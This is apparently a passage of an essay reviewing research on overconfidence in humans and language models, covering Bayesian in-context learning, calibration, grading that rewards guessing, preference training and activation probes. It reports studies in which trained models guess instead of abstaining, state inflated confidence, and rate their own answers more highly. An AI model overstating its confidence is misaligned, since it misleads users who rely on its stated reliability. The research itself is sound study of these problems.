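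Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, set out the general result. Suppose each training sequence comes from a randomly chosen task θ, and the model sees some examples *c* from it before predicting the answer *y* to a new question *x*. The prediction with the lowest average log loss is

*q*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, θ) *p*(θ | *c*) dθ.

The prediction is an average over every task that could have produced the examples, weighted by how probable each task is given the examples. When there are few examples, many tasks remain plausible, so the prediction stays spread out. The prior is the mix of tasks in the training data, so nobody has to supply it.

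The result describes the best possible predictor, given unlimited data and an unlimited network. To test whether real networks come close, Agarwal and colleagues trained small ones on puzzles with known right answers. In one, a secret rule matches each of 20 inputs to a different output, and the model sees the pairs one at a time. The correct probability for each possible output is 1/20 at the start and 1/5 after fifteen pairs, when five outputs remain. There are about 2.4 billion billion possible rules and the training set contained 100,000, so memorising them wouldn't help. The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with under three million parameters (adjustable weights). For inputs it hadn't yet seen in the sequence, only about 2.7% of its probability was in the wrong place. A simpler kind of network of similar capacity failed badly, so the right objective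 isn't enough if the network can't do the computation.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes similar findings by Reuter and colleagues, whose transformers often matched or approached full Bayesian methods on both synthetic and real data. But the researchers had trained these networks specifically for the kind of inference they then tested, whereas a language model learns from whatever people have written.

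### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. On the Bayesian reading, the examples narrow down which of the many tasks in the training data the prompt involves, and the model's answer approximates the average in the formula above. A model given four examples would then be about as uncertain as four examples warrant.

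Falck and colleagues tested one consequence of this reading, that a Bayesian can't learn anything from data it makes up. Suppose a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The model can predict a given patient's result immediately, or it can first invent results for other patients and then predict. Averaged over many sets of invented results, the two predictions should be the same, because the invented results add no evidence. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

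On simulated coin flips, most models passed when they generated half as many flips as they had seen, but failed more often when they generated twice as many. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. They also found that GPT-3.5 was overconfident after small numbers of coin flips, while the older GPT-3 and the open model Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian pattern. GPT-3.5 had further training after pretraining, so the log-loss argument applies less directly to it than to the other two.

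Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail such tests. For instance, a model's predictions shift when the same examples come in a different order, but an exact Bayesian's would not. Chlon and colleagues argue that these failures matter for prediction only as far as they increase log loss. Small samples are the interesting case, because with hundreds of examples a Bayesian and a naïve judge give almost the same answer.

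In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, continued sequences of 0s and 1s. After four symbols, its predictions were about 0.01 bits of log loss (base 2) from those of a Bayesian and 0.15 bits from the raw frequencies. Those figures average over different orders of the same symbols, and a user who supplies only one order gets a somewhat worse prediction.

In a harder task, the model continued a series of paired numbers related by a straight line plus noise. A naïve forecaster fits the best line and treats it as the true line, which is the same mistake as using 1.645σ instead of 1.84σ in the temperature example. After four pairs, Qwen2.5-7B's forecast was closer to the full Bayesian forecast than to the naïve one 95% of the time. But it was still 0.77 bits from the Bayesian forecast, compared with 0.47 after sixteen pairs. The model seems to allow for the small sample,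 but not by the right amount.

### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early evidence that pretraining produces calibration. It concerns questions such as multiple choice, where the whole answer is a single token and log loss applies directly to that answer's probability. Calibration is harder for open questions, because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning, and the training objective does not take meaning into account.

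Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether calibration extends to the meaning of answers. They drew fifty answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence, a form of sample agreement. The tests covered over 650 combinations of model, answer style and question set. The question sets included SimpleQA, which consists of factual questions chosen to be hard. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. A base model can therefore know fairly little and still have confidence that roughly matches its accuracy.

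Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a simple adjustment would improve a miscalibrated model. Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's answers to a question agree, the shared answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of that answer to 60% in all such cases would reduce the average log loss by about 0.02, and training should find such a simple adjustment. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They assume that pretraining finds these adjustments, and have only partial proofs that it does.

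The network must also be able to work out from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. It writes one token at a time, so making "Paris" answers less likely means shifting probabilities from the first word onwards. To test this, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict that distribution before the model began to answer. Models whose distributions the add-on predicted well were also better calibrated. When base models reasoned through a mathematics problem step by step, they usually couldn't predict their final answer at the outset, and they became underconfident.

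### Where the guarantee ends

A Bayesian is calibrated on average over all the cases the prior covers, but can be badly miscalibrated on some of them. In the table above, a judge who recalls four countries out of four inside the range says 83%, which is right on average over all such questions. But among those questions where the true share is 50%, the target is inside only half the time. A test that happened to draw on those questions would show severe overconfidence.

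Nakkiran and colleagues' argument has the same limit. It holds only if the model is well fitted to each question set separately, which is plausible only when the set resembles a reasonably large part of the training data. They wouldn't expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions, which the training text often repeats.

Calibration can also fail when the world changes. Suppose the judge learned that temperatures have a standard deviation of 3 degrees, but the climate has become more variable and the figure is now 4. The judge's 90% intervals will have a hit rate of 78%, whether the judge recalls four days or four hundred. Recalling more days can reduce this overconfidence only if the judge also uses them to revise the estimate of the spread.

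A proper scoring rule doesn't ensure calibration if training continues too long. Image classifiers are sometimes severely overconfident even though they train on the same log loss as language models. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to developers who keep training to lower the error rate after log loss on new images has started to rise. Language-model developers watch log loss on new text closely and stop in time.

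Long answers are another weak point. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token of text that others wrote, but when it generates an answer, it continues from its own words, including its mistakes. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that base models' uncertainty about the next token rises as they write, until it is well above their log loss on human text. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) also treats Bayesian behaviour as only approximate over long stretches of generated text.

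Finally, most people use models that have been further trained to follow instructions. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that this training raised expected calibration error by an average of 13 points across six open models, even though accuracy improved.

### What the view predicts

On the learned-uncertainty view, a base model answering questions much like its training data should be no more overconfident with four examples than with forty. As the evidence shrinks, its intervals should widen and its probabilities should become less extreme, just enough to keep its hit rate the same. The small-sample view predicts that the hit rate will fall instead. A steady fall on such questions would be hard to reconcile with the learned-uncertainty view.

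The view predicts that people who practice with feedback on how often their ranges miss will become less overconfident, even if they still recall only four cases at a time. Studying more facts should help them only to the extent that it teaches them how much the facts vary.

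## The reporting view: overconfidence from how confidence is expressed and rewarded

The United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987. Suppose one person estimates the number at 140 to 150 and another at 50 to 300. Only the second range contains the right answer. But in experiments reported in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), 90% of people who had just learned the true figure thought the first estimate was better.

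If listeners prefer narrow answers, speakers have a reason to give them, even when they know a safe range would be much wider. On the reporting view, language models acquire a similar tendency from how developers grade and reward their answers.

### Narrow ranges as a choice

A simple model shows how calibrated beliefs could produce badly overprecise ranges. Suppose a speaker loses one point for every unit of width in a range, and *k* points for every unit by which the truth falls outside it. Raising the upper limit by one unit costs a point for certain and saves *k* points if the truth lies above it, so it is worth doing as long as the chance of that is more than 1/*k*. The same goes for the lower limit. The best range therefore leaves out a probability of 1/*k* at each end, and its hit rate is

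1 − 2/*k*.

With *k* = 40, the speaker does best by giving an honest 95% interval. With *k* = 4, the speaker's beliefs are the same, but the best range has a hit rate of only 50%.

Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 43 people for 95% intervals on 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. Only 43% of the intervals contained the truth, which is the model's hit rate when *k* is about 3.5. Another 44 people answered the same questions as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. They chose a scale, such as decades or centuries, and marked one interval on it. Their intervals weren't significantly narrower than the first group's, and 46% contained the truth, excluding answers that covered the whole range on offer. People seem to have given similar intervals whether the researchers asked for near-certainty or for an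 answer they felt comfortable with.

Participants did widen their answers when they knew less. On the five scales that didn't guarantee a hit, the hit rate stayed between 37% and 56%. If everyone had given their best guess on the same scale every time, it would have ranged from 5% on the finest scale to 67% on the coarsest. The model predicts a steady hit rate because the rate depends only on *k*. A person who learns more therefore gives a narrower range but misses just as often. The small-sample view makes the same prediction for a different reason, so the steady hit rate can't distinguish between the two explanations.

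People who answer this way aren't obviously unreasonable. Yaniv and Foster calculated the factor by which each person would have had to widen their ranges to reach a 95% hit rate. The lowest factor was 5 and the median was 17. Widening an estimate of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United States by a factor of 5 gives 80 to 380 million, and widening it by a factor of 17 gives a range that extends below zero. A listener can tell at once whether an answer is informative, but may not find out for months whether it was accurate. The habit of giving informative answers works well in conversation and may carry over to the laboratory. Someone who understood the request for 95% and still gave a narrow range made a mistake about what to say, but needn't have held an overconfident belief.

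The pressure to give a narrow range also depends on the question. "Forty to sixty million" is a more informative answer than "thirty to ninety million" when someone asks how many people live in Burma. But when someone asks for a number that the population is 95% likely to exceed, thirty million is as specific an answer as forty million. If the reporting view is right, people should therefore be less overconfident when they give each limit separately, as they should be when they judge a range that someone else supplies.

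The factor of 17 is hard to reconcile with this view, however. If people's beliefs followed a bell curve, a range with a 43% hit rate would need to be only about 3.5 times as wide to reach 95%. Unless people privately allowed for enormous errors, they were too sure of their answers as well as too eager to give informative ones.

### Overconfidence without a stated range

If people narrow their ranges to help the listener, the width of those ranges should depend on what the listener wants the answer for. Kaesler, Welsh and Semmler (2016), in *Predicting Overprecision in Range Estimation*, cite work by Haran, Radzevick and Moore in which varying the listener's purpose didn't affect overprecision. Kaesler and colleagues add that it isn't clear why anyone should try to be informative for an experimenter. The reporting view could still hold if the habit is too ingrained for a line of instructions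 to change, or if, as they suggest, it comes from a personal dislike of leaving questions open. Either explanation makes the view harder to test, because it no longer predicts that people will adapt to their audience.

Researchers can also test the view by measuring people's uncertainty without asking for a range. For example, a caterer might have to guess how many guests will come, when each surplus meal costs three times as much as each missing one. The best order is the number that attendance has a 25% chance of falling below. If the caterer's beliefs follow a bell curve, that is about 20 meals below the best guess when the standard deviation is 30 guests, and about 4 below when it is 6. Researchers can therefore infer how uncertain the caterer is from the size of the adjustment.

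*A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* used this approach and found robust overprecision. People adjusted their estimates less than they should have, given what they knew. A wish to sound informative doesn't easily explain that. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, found that people are also overconfident when they spread probability over all possible values. They conclude that people are aware of the gaps in their knowledge but don't know how to allow for them. This conclusion is closer to the small-sample view, and it suggests that the reporting view explains at most part of people's overconfidence.

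In one version of the view, knowledge does help. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) point out that a person who knows enough about a subject can find an answer that is both precise enough to be useful and broad enough to be confident in. Someone who knows too little has to give up one or the other. Participants could make their answers as broad as they liked, but to be informative, they often gave answers they weren't confident enough in, particularly when they knew little. Being able to say "don't know" let them avoid this conflict. On this account, learning more reduces overconfidence by making the conflict rarer, and letting people decline to answer also reduces it.

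### Grading that rewards guesses

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the models to students facing a hard exam. Guessing improves the models' scores, so developers who optimise for these tests end up with models that guess.

Suppose a model answering 100 questions is certain of 60 answers, all of which are correct, and has a 20% chance of being right on each of the other 40. The table shows its expected score if it always answers and if it abstains when unsure.

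| Policy | Right | Wrong | No answer | Usual score | Score with a point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | 36 |
| Abstain when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The model knows exactly the same things in both rows. Under the usual grading, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a 1% chance is worth taking. If each error costs *c* points, a guess earns

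*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The penalty therefore sets a confidence threshold. To make a model abstain unless it is at least *t* sure, the examiner sets *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the tests that dominate leaderboards. They don't think adding separate tests for hallucination would be enough, presumably because developers would still try to raise their scores on the main tests. Some tests, such as AA-Omniscience, do report how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained.

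This argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. Ordinary grading ignores stated confidence, so "Lyon, but I'm only 20% sure" scores the same as "Lyon", and a model gains nothing by either admitting or hiding doubt. A false answer doesn't always mean that a model is miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues also argue that pretraining produces errors wherever a network can't tell true statements from false ones, and a model that gives such a statement a 20% probability may still be calibrated.

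### How preference training favours confident answers

Training on people's preferences comes closer to rewarding overconfidence directly. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe work by Leng and colleagues in which reward models often gave higher scores to high-confidence answers, whether or not they were correct.

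Even a mild preference for confident answers among raters can greatly reduce how often a model hedges. Suppose raters compare a hedged and a confident version of the same answer and choose the confident one 60% of the time. In the standard model of such comparisons, the difference in reward between the two versions is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Training usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the original model. The best policy then multiplies the odds of the confident version by *e* to the power 0.41/β. With β = 0.1, the odds go up by a factor of about 58, so a model that used to hedge half the time will hedge less than 2% of the time.

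The same arithmetic applies to the answers themselves. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the trained model may give A almost every time. A's sample agreement and token probability will then both be high, even though training has not made A more likely to be true. Xiao and colleagues, whom Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite, call a similar effect "preference collapse".

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 was an early reference for the problem. Its calibration plots showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after further training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six newer open models and found the same decline on every measure of confidence they used. The table gives the models' average expected calibration errors, in percentage points, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

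| Reading of confidence | Base model | After further training, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the four options | 6 | 22 |
| Token probability of "true" when asked if an answer is correct | 10 | 29 |
| Verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" | 34 | 50 |
| Stated percentage | 39 | 61 |

The further training had several parts, so the comparison can't show how much of the damage came from preferences.

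But the base models' stated percentages were already 39 points off, before any preference training. The second and fourth rows cover the same answers and differ mainly in whether the researchers read a probability the network computed or a number it wrote. Rewards for sounding confident can't have caused that gap in the base models. One possibility, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues take from Xiong and colleagues, is that models imitate how people express confidence. A model could then be well calibrated in predicting text but badly calibrated in stating its own confidence.

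### Internal signals and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for a better signal of accuracy than the confidence that models state. They studied the activations of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a network produces as it reads a question. The researchers fitted a probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict how often the model would answer the question correctly in fifty attempts. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, although the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence.

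They fitted a second probe to predict the confidence the model would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The cosine of the angle between the two directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. So a change in the activations that raised the predicted accuracy would leave the predicted confidence almost unchanged.

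To test whether the confidence direction affects what a model writes, Miao and Ungar used prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence about the same questions. They subtracted the average activations behind low ratings from those behind high ones, then added multiples of this difference to the model's activations as it generated its confidence rating. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45% with nothing added, 18% with the most negative multiple and 86% with the most positive. Differences computed from base models also changed the stated confidence of the versions trained to follow instructions.

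They then set the strength separately for each question so that the stated confidence matched the first probe's estimate of accuracy. Expected calibration error on the mathematics problems fell from 14.9 points to 3.7 for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the knowledge they need but don't read out the signal properly. The experiments show that the information is present, but not that a model could use it unaided. The researchers trained the probe on questions they had already marked, then adjusted its output using more marked questions. The probe may partly detect features that make a question hard, such as its topic, rather than the model's estimate of its own chances of being right. It's also unclear whether the result holds for larger models.

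How the researchers asked for confidence mattered too. When they asked for a rating without a solution, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy partly agreed, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When they asked for a solution and a rating together, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar suggest that the network treats signs of effort as signs of progress, which would raise its confidence on the hardest problems. This may be a weakness of small models, since Meyer and colleagues got relatively good results by asking two much more capable models for an answer and a confidence percentage together.

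Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues shifted models' stated confidence without changing the network. They showed a model a question and an answer, placing the answer either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply, and asked how likely it was to be correct. On MMLU, the six open models stated higher confidence in answers labelled as their own, by an average of 18 points when giving percentages and 27 points when using a verbal scale. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points. Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. For answers labelled as the models' own, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the measure.

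The researchers attributed all four options to the model in turn, so the attribution gave no information about which option was correct. A model that usually chooses well can reasonably trust its own choices more than a user's random suggestions, so this design probably exaggerates how overconfident the models would be about answers they had really chosen. The effect also appeared on three sets of open questions, which listed no options, where confidence averaged 8 to 20 points higher for the models' own answers. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to get a less inflated rating, without new knowledge or evidence.

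A similar gap appears in decisions about whether to answer at all. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a mix of questions they could answer and unanswerable ones, which either had no answer or came with a passage that didn't contain it. Before a model wrote anything, the researchers compared its score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an "I don't know". The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but on 27% of the unanswerable questions the answer word scored higher.

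Some parts of the network pushed towards answering in the earlier layers, while others pushed towards abstaining in later layers, often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small classifier trained on those parts' activations made the right choice 12.2 points more often than the models' own margin did, and the gains carried over to tests it hadn't trained on. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. As with Miao and Ungar, correcting the failure required a classifier trained on the right answers. The study doesn't show what caused the failure either, though grading that rewards guesses would be expected to produce a bias towards answering.

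### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Developers can also reward calibration directly. A method called RLCR, which Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe and test, has a model solve a problem and state its confidence *c* in the answer. The reward is

*z* − (*c* − *z*)²,

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out at

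*p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

The model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence *c* equals *p*, its chance of being right. That maximum is *p*², so the model also gains by finding answers more likely to be right. Ordinary grading gives a guess the same score whatever confidence the model states. Here, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.04 on average if the model states 20% confidence, and −0.6 if it claims certainty.

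Not every proper scoring rule would work here. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier penalty, a guess with a 20% chance of being right would earn −0.3 on average, even if the model reported its confidence honestly. The model could do better by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and reporting 0% confidence, which earns zero.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, its calibration error fell but its AUROC didn't improve. The model became less confident overall but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

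Wang and colleagues trace this to the confidence levels that models use before the training starts. In three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses stated confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on the rewards for responses it actually produces. If a model states 20% confidence only once in a thousand responses, training does little on average to make it state 20% more often, even if doing so would be highly rewarded.

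Their remedy is an earlier round of training on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. They have the model attempt each question 50 times and set the target confidence for each attempt halfway between the model's success rate and that attempt's result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model succeeds 30 times, its success rate is 60%, so right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. The average target still equals the success rate: (0.6 × 80%) + (0.4 × 30%) = 60%. They train on equal numbers of examples at each target level, and they don't train the model to imitate the reasoning behind its wrong answers.

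Across sixteen tests and five methods of rewarding calibration, models that started with this training had lower calibration error and were better at separating right from wrong answers, with about the same accuracy. The training was in mathematics, but the tests also included general reasoning, so at least some of the benefit carried over to new kinds of task.

This is good evidence that rewards affect overconfidence, but the learned-uncertainty view also predicts this effect, since the reward contains a proper scoring rule. If the reporting view is right, the model already has a good internal estimate and should only need to learn to state it, so a probe of its activations should predict accuracy about as well before the training as after. If the learned-uncertainty view is right, the training teaches the model to judge its chances better, so the probe should improve too.

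### Changing the incentive alone

The reporting view predicts that changing how a judge's answers are rewarded will change its overconfidence, even if its stored knowledge and the evidence it uses stay the same. People who lose one point for each unit of their range's width, and 40 points for each unit by which the range misses the true value, should give ranges that contain the true value about 95% of the time. If they understand the rule, care about the points and still miss half the time, their beliefs must be overconfident as well as their reports. Models that lose marks for errors during training should abstain more often on the questions they are most likely to get wrong.

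The reporting view also predicts that more knowledge won't fix overconfidence if the incentives stay the same. A larger model may make fewer errors simply because it can answer more questions. On the questions it still can't answer, ordinary grading still rewards guessing, and raters who like confident answers still reward sounding sure.

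## What training, expertise and memory do to human overconfidence

In 2004, Hansson and colleagues tested whether people who have studied a subject for longer give ranges that contain the truth more often, as they should if knowledge cures overconfidence. They made up incomes for 136 fictitious companies in five fictitious regions. Twenty-six people trained by going through the companies one at a time with feedback, half of them covering the whole list twice and the other half four times. Everyone then gave a best guess for each company's income, along with ranges at 50%, 80% and 100% confidence.

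The people with more training gave significantly more correct best guesses, but their ranges were no better calibrated. Both groups were overconfident, and the naïve sampling model fitted both best with a sample of five recalled cases. By the formula (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), a range from the lowest to the highest of five cases contains the truth 67% of the time, however certain the person is. Extra training put more incomes into long-term memory, but people still seemed to draw on about five, as the small-sample view predicts if memory limits how many cases they use.

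The result is also evidence, though weaker, against the learned-uncertainty view. Each person completed 272 or 544 training trials, plenty to learn how much incomes vary, and someone who had learned that could have given calibrated ranges from very few recalled cases. But people gave ranges only in the final test, so they couldn't find out how often their ranges missed. Under the learned-uncertainty view, that is the kind of feedback that should help most.

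With 13 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. In a later study by Kaesler and colleagues, individual hit rates had a standard deviation of 17 points. If hit rates varied that much here, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the extra training raised the average hit rate by almost 20 points.

The test also used the same companies as the training, so the group with more training should have had a higher hit rate just from remembering answers. It didn't, perhaps because the groups didn't differ enough in what they remembered. The two groups' ranges also differed in width, and Hansson and colleagues acknowledge that their model didn't predict this. If both groups had simply described five recalled cases, their ranges should have been about equally wide.

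Lindskog and colleagues avoided this problem by also asking about companies that students had never seen. Their four-case model fitted the guesses best, and it implies that students had stored the revenues of about 50 of the 60 companies they studied. When the researchers fitted the models to each student separately, the four-case model's advantage over the model that used every stored value fell just short of significance. A fourth experiment varied the amount of training, and the four-case model again did better. These results favour the small-sample view, but they concern single guesses and so don't measure overconfidence.

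### Which values people remember

In 2008, Hansson, Juslin and Winman tested the role of memory capacity in the same kind of experiment. As Kaesler and colleagues describe it, participants learned facts about fictitious companies, then gave a best guess and an 80% range for each. The researchers also measured digit span, the longest string of digits a person can hold in mind and repeat. People with longer spans were less overprecise. The share of values that participants had recalled correctly, a measure of stored knowledge, didn't predict overprecision. Juslin counts the link with memory capacity among the new phenomena that the naïve sampling model predicted.

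The strongest predictor, however, was the variance of the values a person had correctly recalled. When the researchers divided participants at the median, the half whose recalled values varied less were almost twice as overprecise as the other half.

For example, suppose someone remembers mostly middling incomes, so that the values they can recall vary only 60% as much as the full set. If incomes follow a bell curve, a naïve 80% range based on four cases has a hit rate of 61% when the cases come from the full set and 43% when they come from the narrower set. Overprecision rises from 19 points to 37, an increase close to the difference between the two halves of the participants. Two people who each remember forty companies can therefore differ greatly in overconfidence, depending on which forty they remember.

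This supports the learned-uncertainty view's central distinction between knowing many facts and knowing how much they vary. The number of facts made no detectable difference, while the variation among them mattered more than anything else the researchers measured. It also corrects the simplest version of the small-sample view, which leaves the contents of long-term memory out of the calculation. They can be left out only if the stored cases are a fair sample of the world.

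People's ranges seem to have depended on the incomes they could still recall, which fits Juslin's claim that people rebuild a distribution from remembered examples when they need it. The finding doesn't show that people store the variation separately, since someone who had learned the spread of incomes during training could give wide enough ranges even after forgetting the extreme values. The evidence is only correlational, but an experiment could test whether recall affects the ranges by giving two groups the same number of companies to learn and making the extreme incomes easier for one group to remember.

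### Looking for the memory effect elsewhere

Kaesler and colleagues looked for the effect of memory span on general-knowledge questions. They gave 49 people in Adelaide a digit-span test and then asked them for 80% ranges on twenty questions about geography, sport, big business and history. The ranges contained the right answer about 29% of the time. Digit span was almost uncorrelated with overprecision (a correlation of −0.06).

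Need for closure, the desire to settle a question instead of putting up with uncertainty, was a better predictor. The researchers measured it by how much people agreed with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". People with a higher need for closure gave narrower ranges. Need for closure also correlated with overprecision, but the relationship was not significant once the analysis included digit span and general confidence. Kaesler and colleagues conclude that motives matter as well as memory limits, which favours the reporting view.

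The study is too small to rule out the memory effect. With 49 people, a correlation of −0.06 is compatible with a true value from about −0.34 to 0.22, and the small-sample view doesn't predict a large correlation. Suppose that a person whose digit span is one standard deviation longer recalls five cases instead of four. For quantities that follow a bell curve, the hit rate of a naïve 80% range then rises from 61% to 65%. Because hit rates have a standard deviation of 17 points among people, this rise implies a correlation of about −0.24 between digit span and overprecision. A study would need roughly 140 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With twenty questions per person, chance alone would also account for about a third of the variance in hit rates between people.

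In Kaesler and colleagues' data, people with longer digit spans tended to give wider ranges, as the small-sample view predicts, though the correlation of −0.27 just missed significance. Kaesler and colleagues describe this relationship as opposite to the prediction, but they ranked each question's ranges with the widest as number 1, so a negative correlation means that longer digit spans went with wider ranges.

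The two studies also measured memory span differently. Kaesler and colleagues used a simple repeat-back test, while the 2008 score apparently combined repeating digits with putting them in order, which also tests the ability to work with information held in mind. The 2008 study controlled what participants knew about the companies. When people rely on general knowledge instead, one may remember a varied set of African populations and another only the largest, and such differences could hide the effect of memory span. Kaesler and colleagues accept this possibility, but add that if the effect appears only in the laboratory, the model is of doubtful use elsewhere.

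Need for closure doesn't clearly favour the reporting view either. Kaesler and colleagues point out that people who want a quick answer may stop searching sooner. They would then have fewer cases in mind, and their narrow ranges would honestly reflect that smaller sample. The study didn't record how long people searched or what they thought of, so its results could reflect either a dislike of vague answers or a short search.

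Other attempts to link memory with overconfidence are less relevant. According to *Individual differences in higher-level cognitive abilities do not predict overconfidence*, working memory did not predict overconfidence in an air traffic control simulation. But the study defined overconfidence as overrating one's own awareness of the situation, which is closer to overestimation than to overprecision.

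Older people have had longer to learn, but their short-term memory has usually declined. If the number of recalled cases matters most, they should produce worse ranges than younger people but be no worse at judging ranges that someone else supplies. The thesis *A naïve sampling model of intuitive confidence intervals* reports this pattern. Overconfidence rose with age when people produced ranges but not when they judged probabilities.

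Prims and Moore (2017) found nearly the reverse in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*. In the first of their five studies, 183 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs, then assigned probabilities to each score from 0 to 10 that they and another participant could have got. Older people were no more accurate, but they were slightly more certain (a correlation of 0.16). Across the five studies, the link between age and certainty was strongest when people assigned probabilities, and it didn't appear when they gave ranges. The two sets of results conflict on where age matters, so they don't help much in choosing between the views. Decades of extra experience didn't make people better calibrated in either set.

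### Experts and their ranges

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% ranges on forty questions. Half the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. The professionals were older and more often male, and if the questions had covered only one topic, differences like these could have looked like effects of expertise. The researchers told participants to expect about four misses in forty.

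| Type of question | Experts' hit rate | Novices' hit rate | Midpoints of experts' ranges | Width of experts' ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 44% | 41% | Closer to the truth | Narrower |
| Quantities | 43% | 36% | Closer to the truth | No reliable difference |

On percentage questions, such as what share of the university's students were graduates, experts' and novices' hit rates didn't differ significantly. The experts' greater knowledge put their ranges closer to the truth, but they also made the ranges narrower, which cancelled the benefit. If a novice's ranges are typically 20 points wide and centred 15 points from the truth, an expert who halves both figures will miss just as often.

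On quantity questions, the experts' advantage of 7 points was significant. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that this is an exception. The true answers to the industry questions averaged over 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions, so students may have had trouble making their ranges wide enough. That explanation is plausible, but it would still mean that knowledge helped, since the professionals presumably had a better idea of how widely figures in their industry vary. Even so, the gain closed only 7 of the 54 points between the novices' hit rate and the 90% they claimed.

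These fairly steady hit rates, like Yaniv and Foster's results, fit both the small-sample view and the reporting view. They are only weak evidence against the learned-uncertainty view, because knowing a university or an industry well doesn't give people practice at estimating its statistics.

McKenzie and colleagues also review studies of people who do make estimates for a living. Russo and Schoemaker found that professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management typically had hit rates of 40% to 60% on 90% and 95% ranges in their own fields. Önkal and colleagues compared professional forecasters of exchange rates with well-informed novices. The professionals' best guesses tended to be more accurate, but both groups' 90% ranges had hit rates between 40% and 56%. Unlike the experts on the percentage questions, these forecasters didn't give narrower ranges than the novices, so experts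 whose best guesses are more accurate don't always give narrower ranges.

*Are experts overconfident?* (2023), a review of the wider literature, concludes that experts are overprecise whether researchers define expertise by experience, performance on knowledge tests or job title. Results for overestimation are more mixed. The few studies of overplacement, which mostly define experts by their knowledge, find that experts tend to rank themselves too low.

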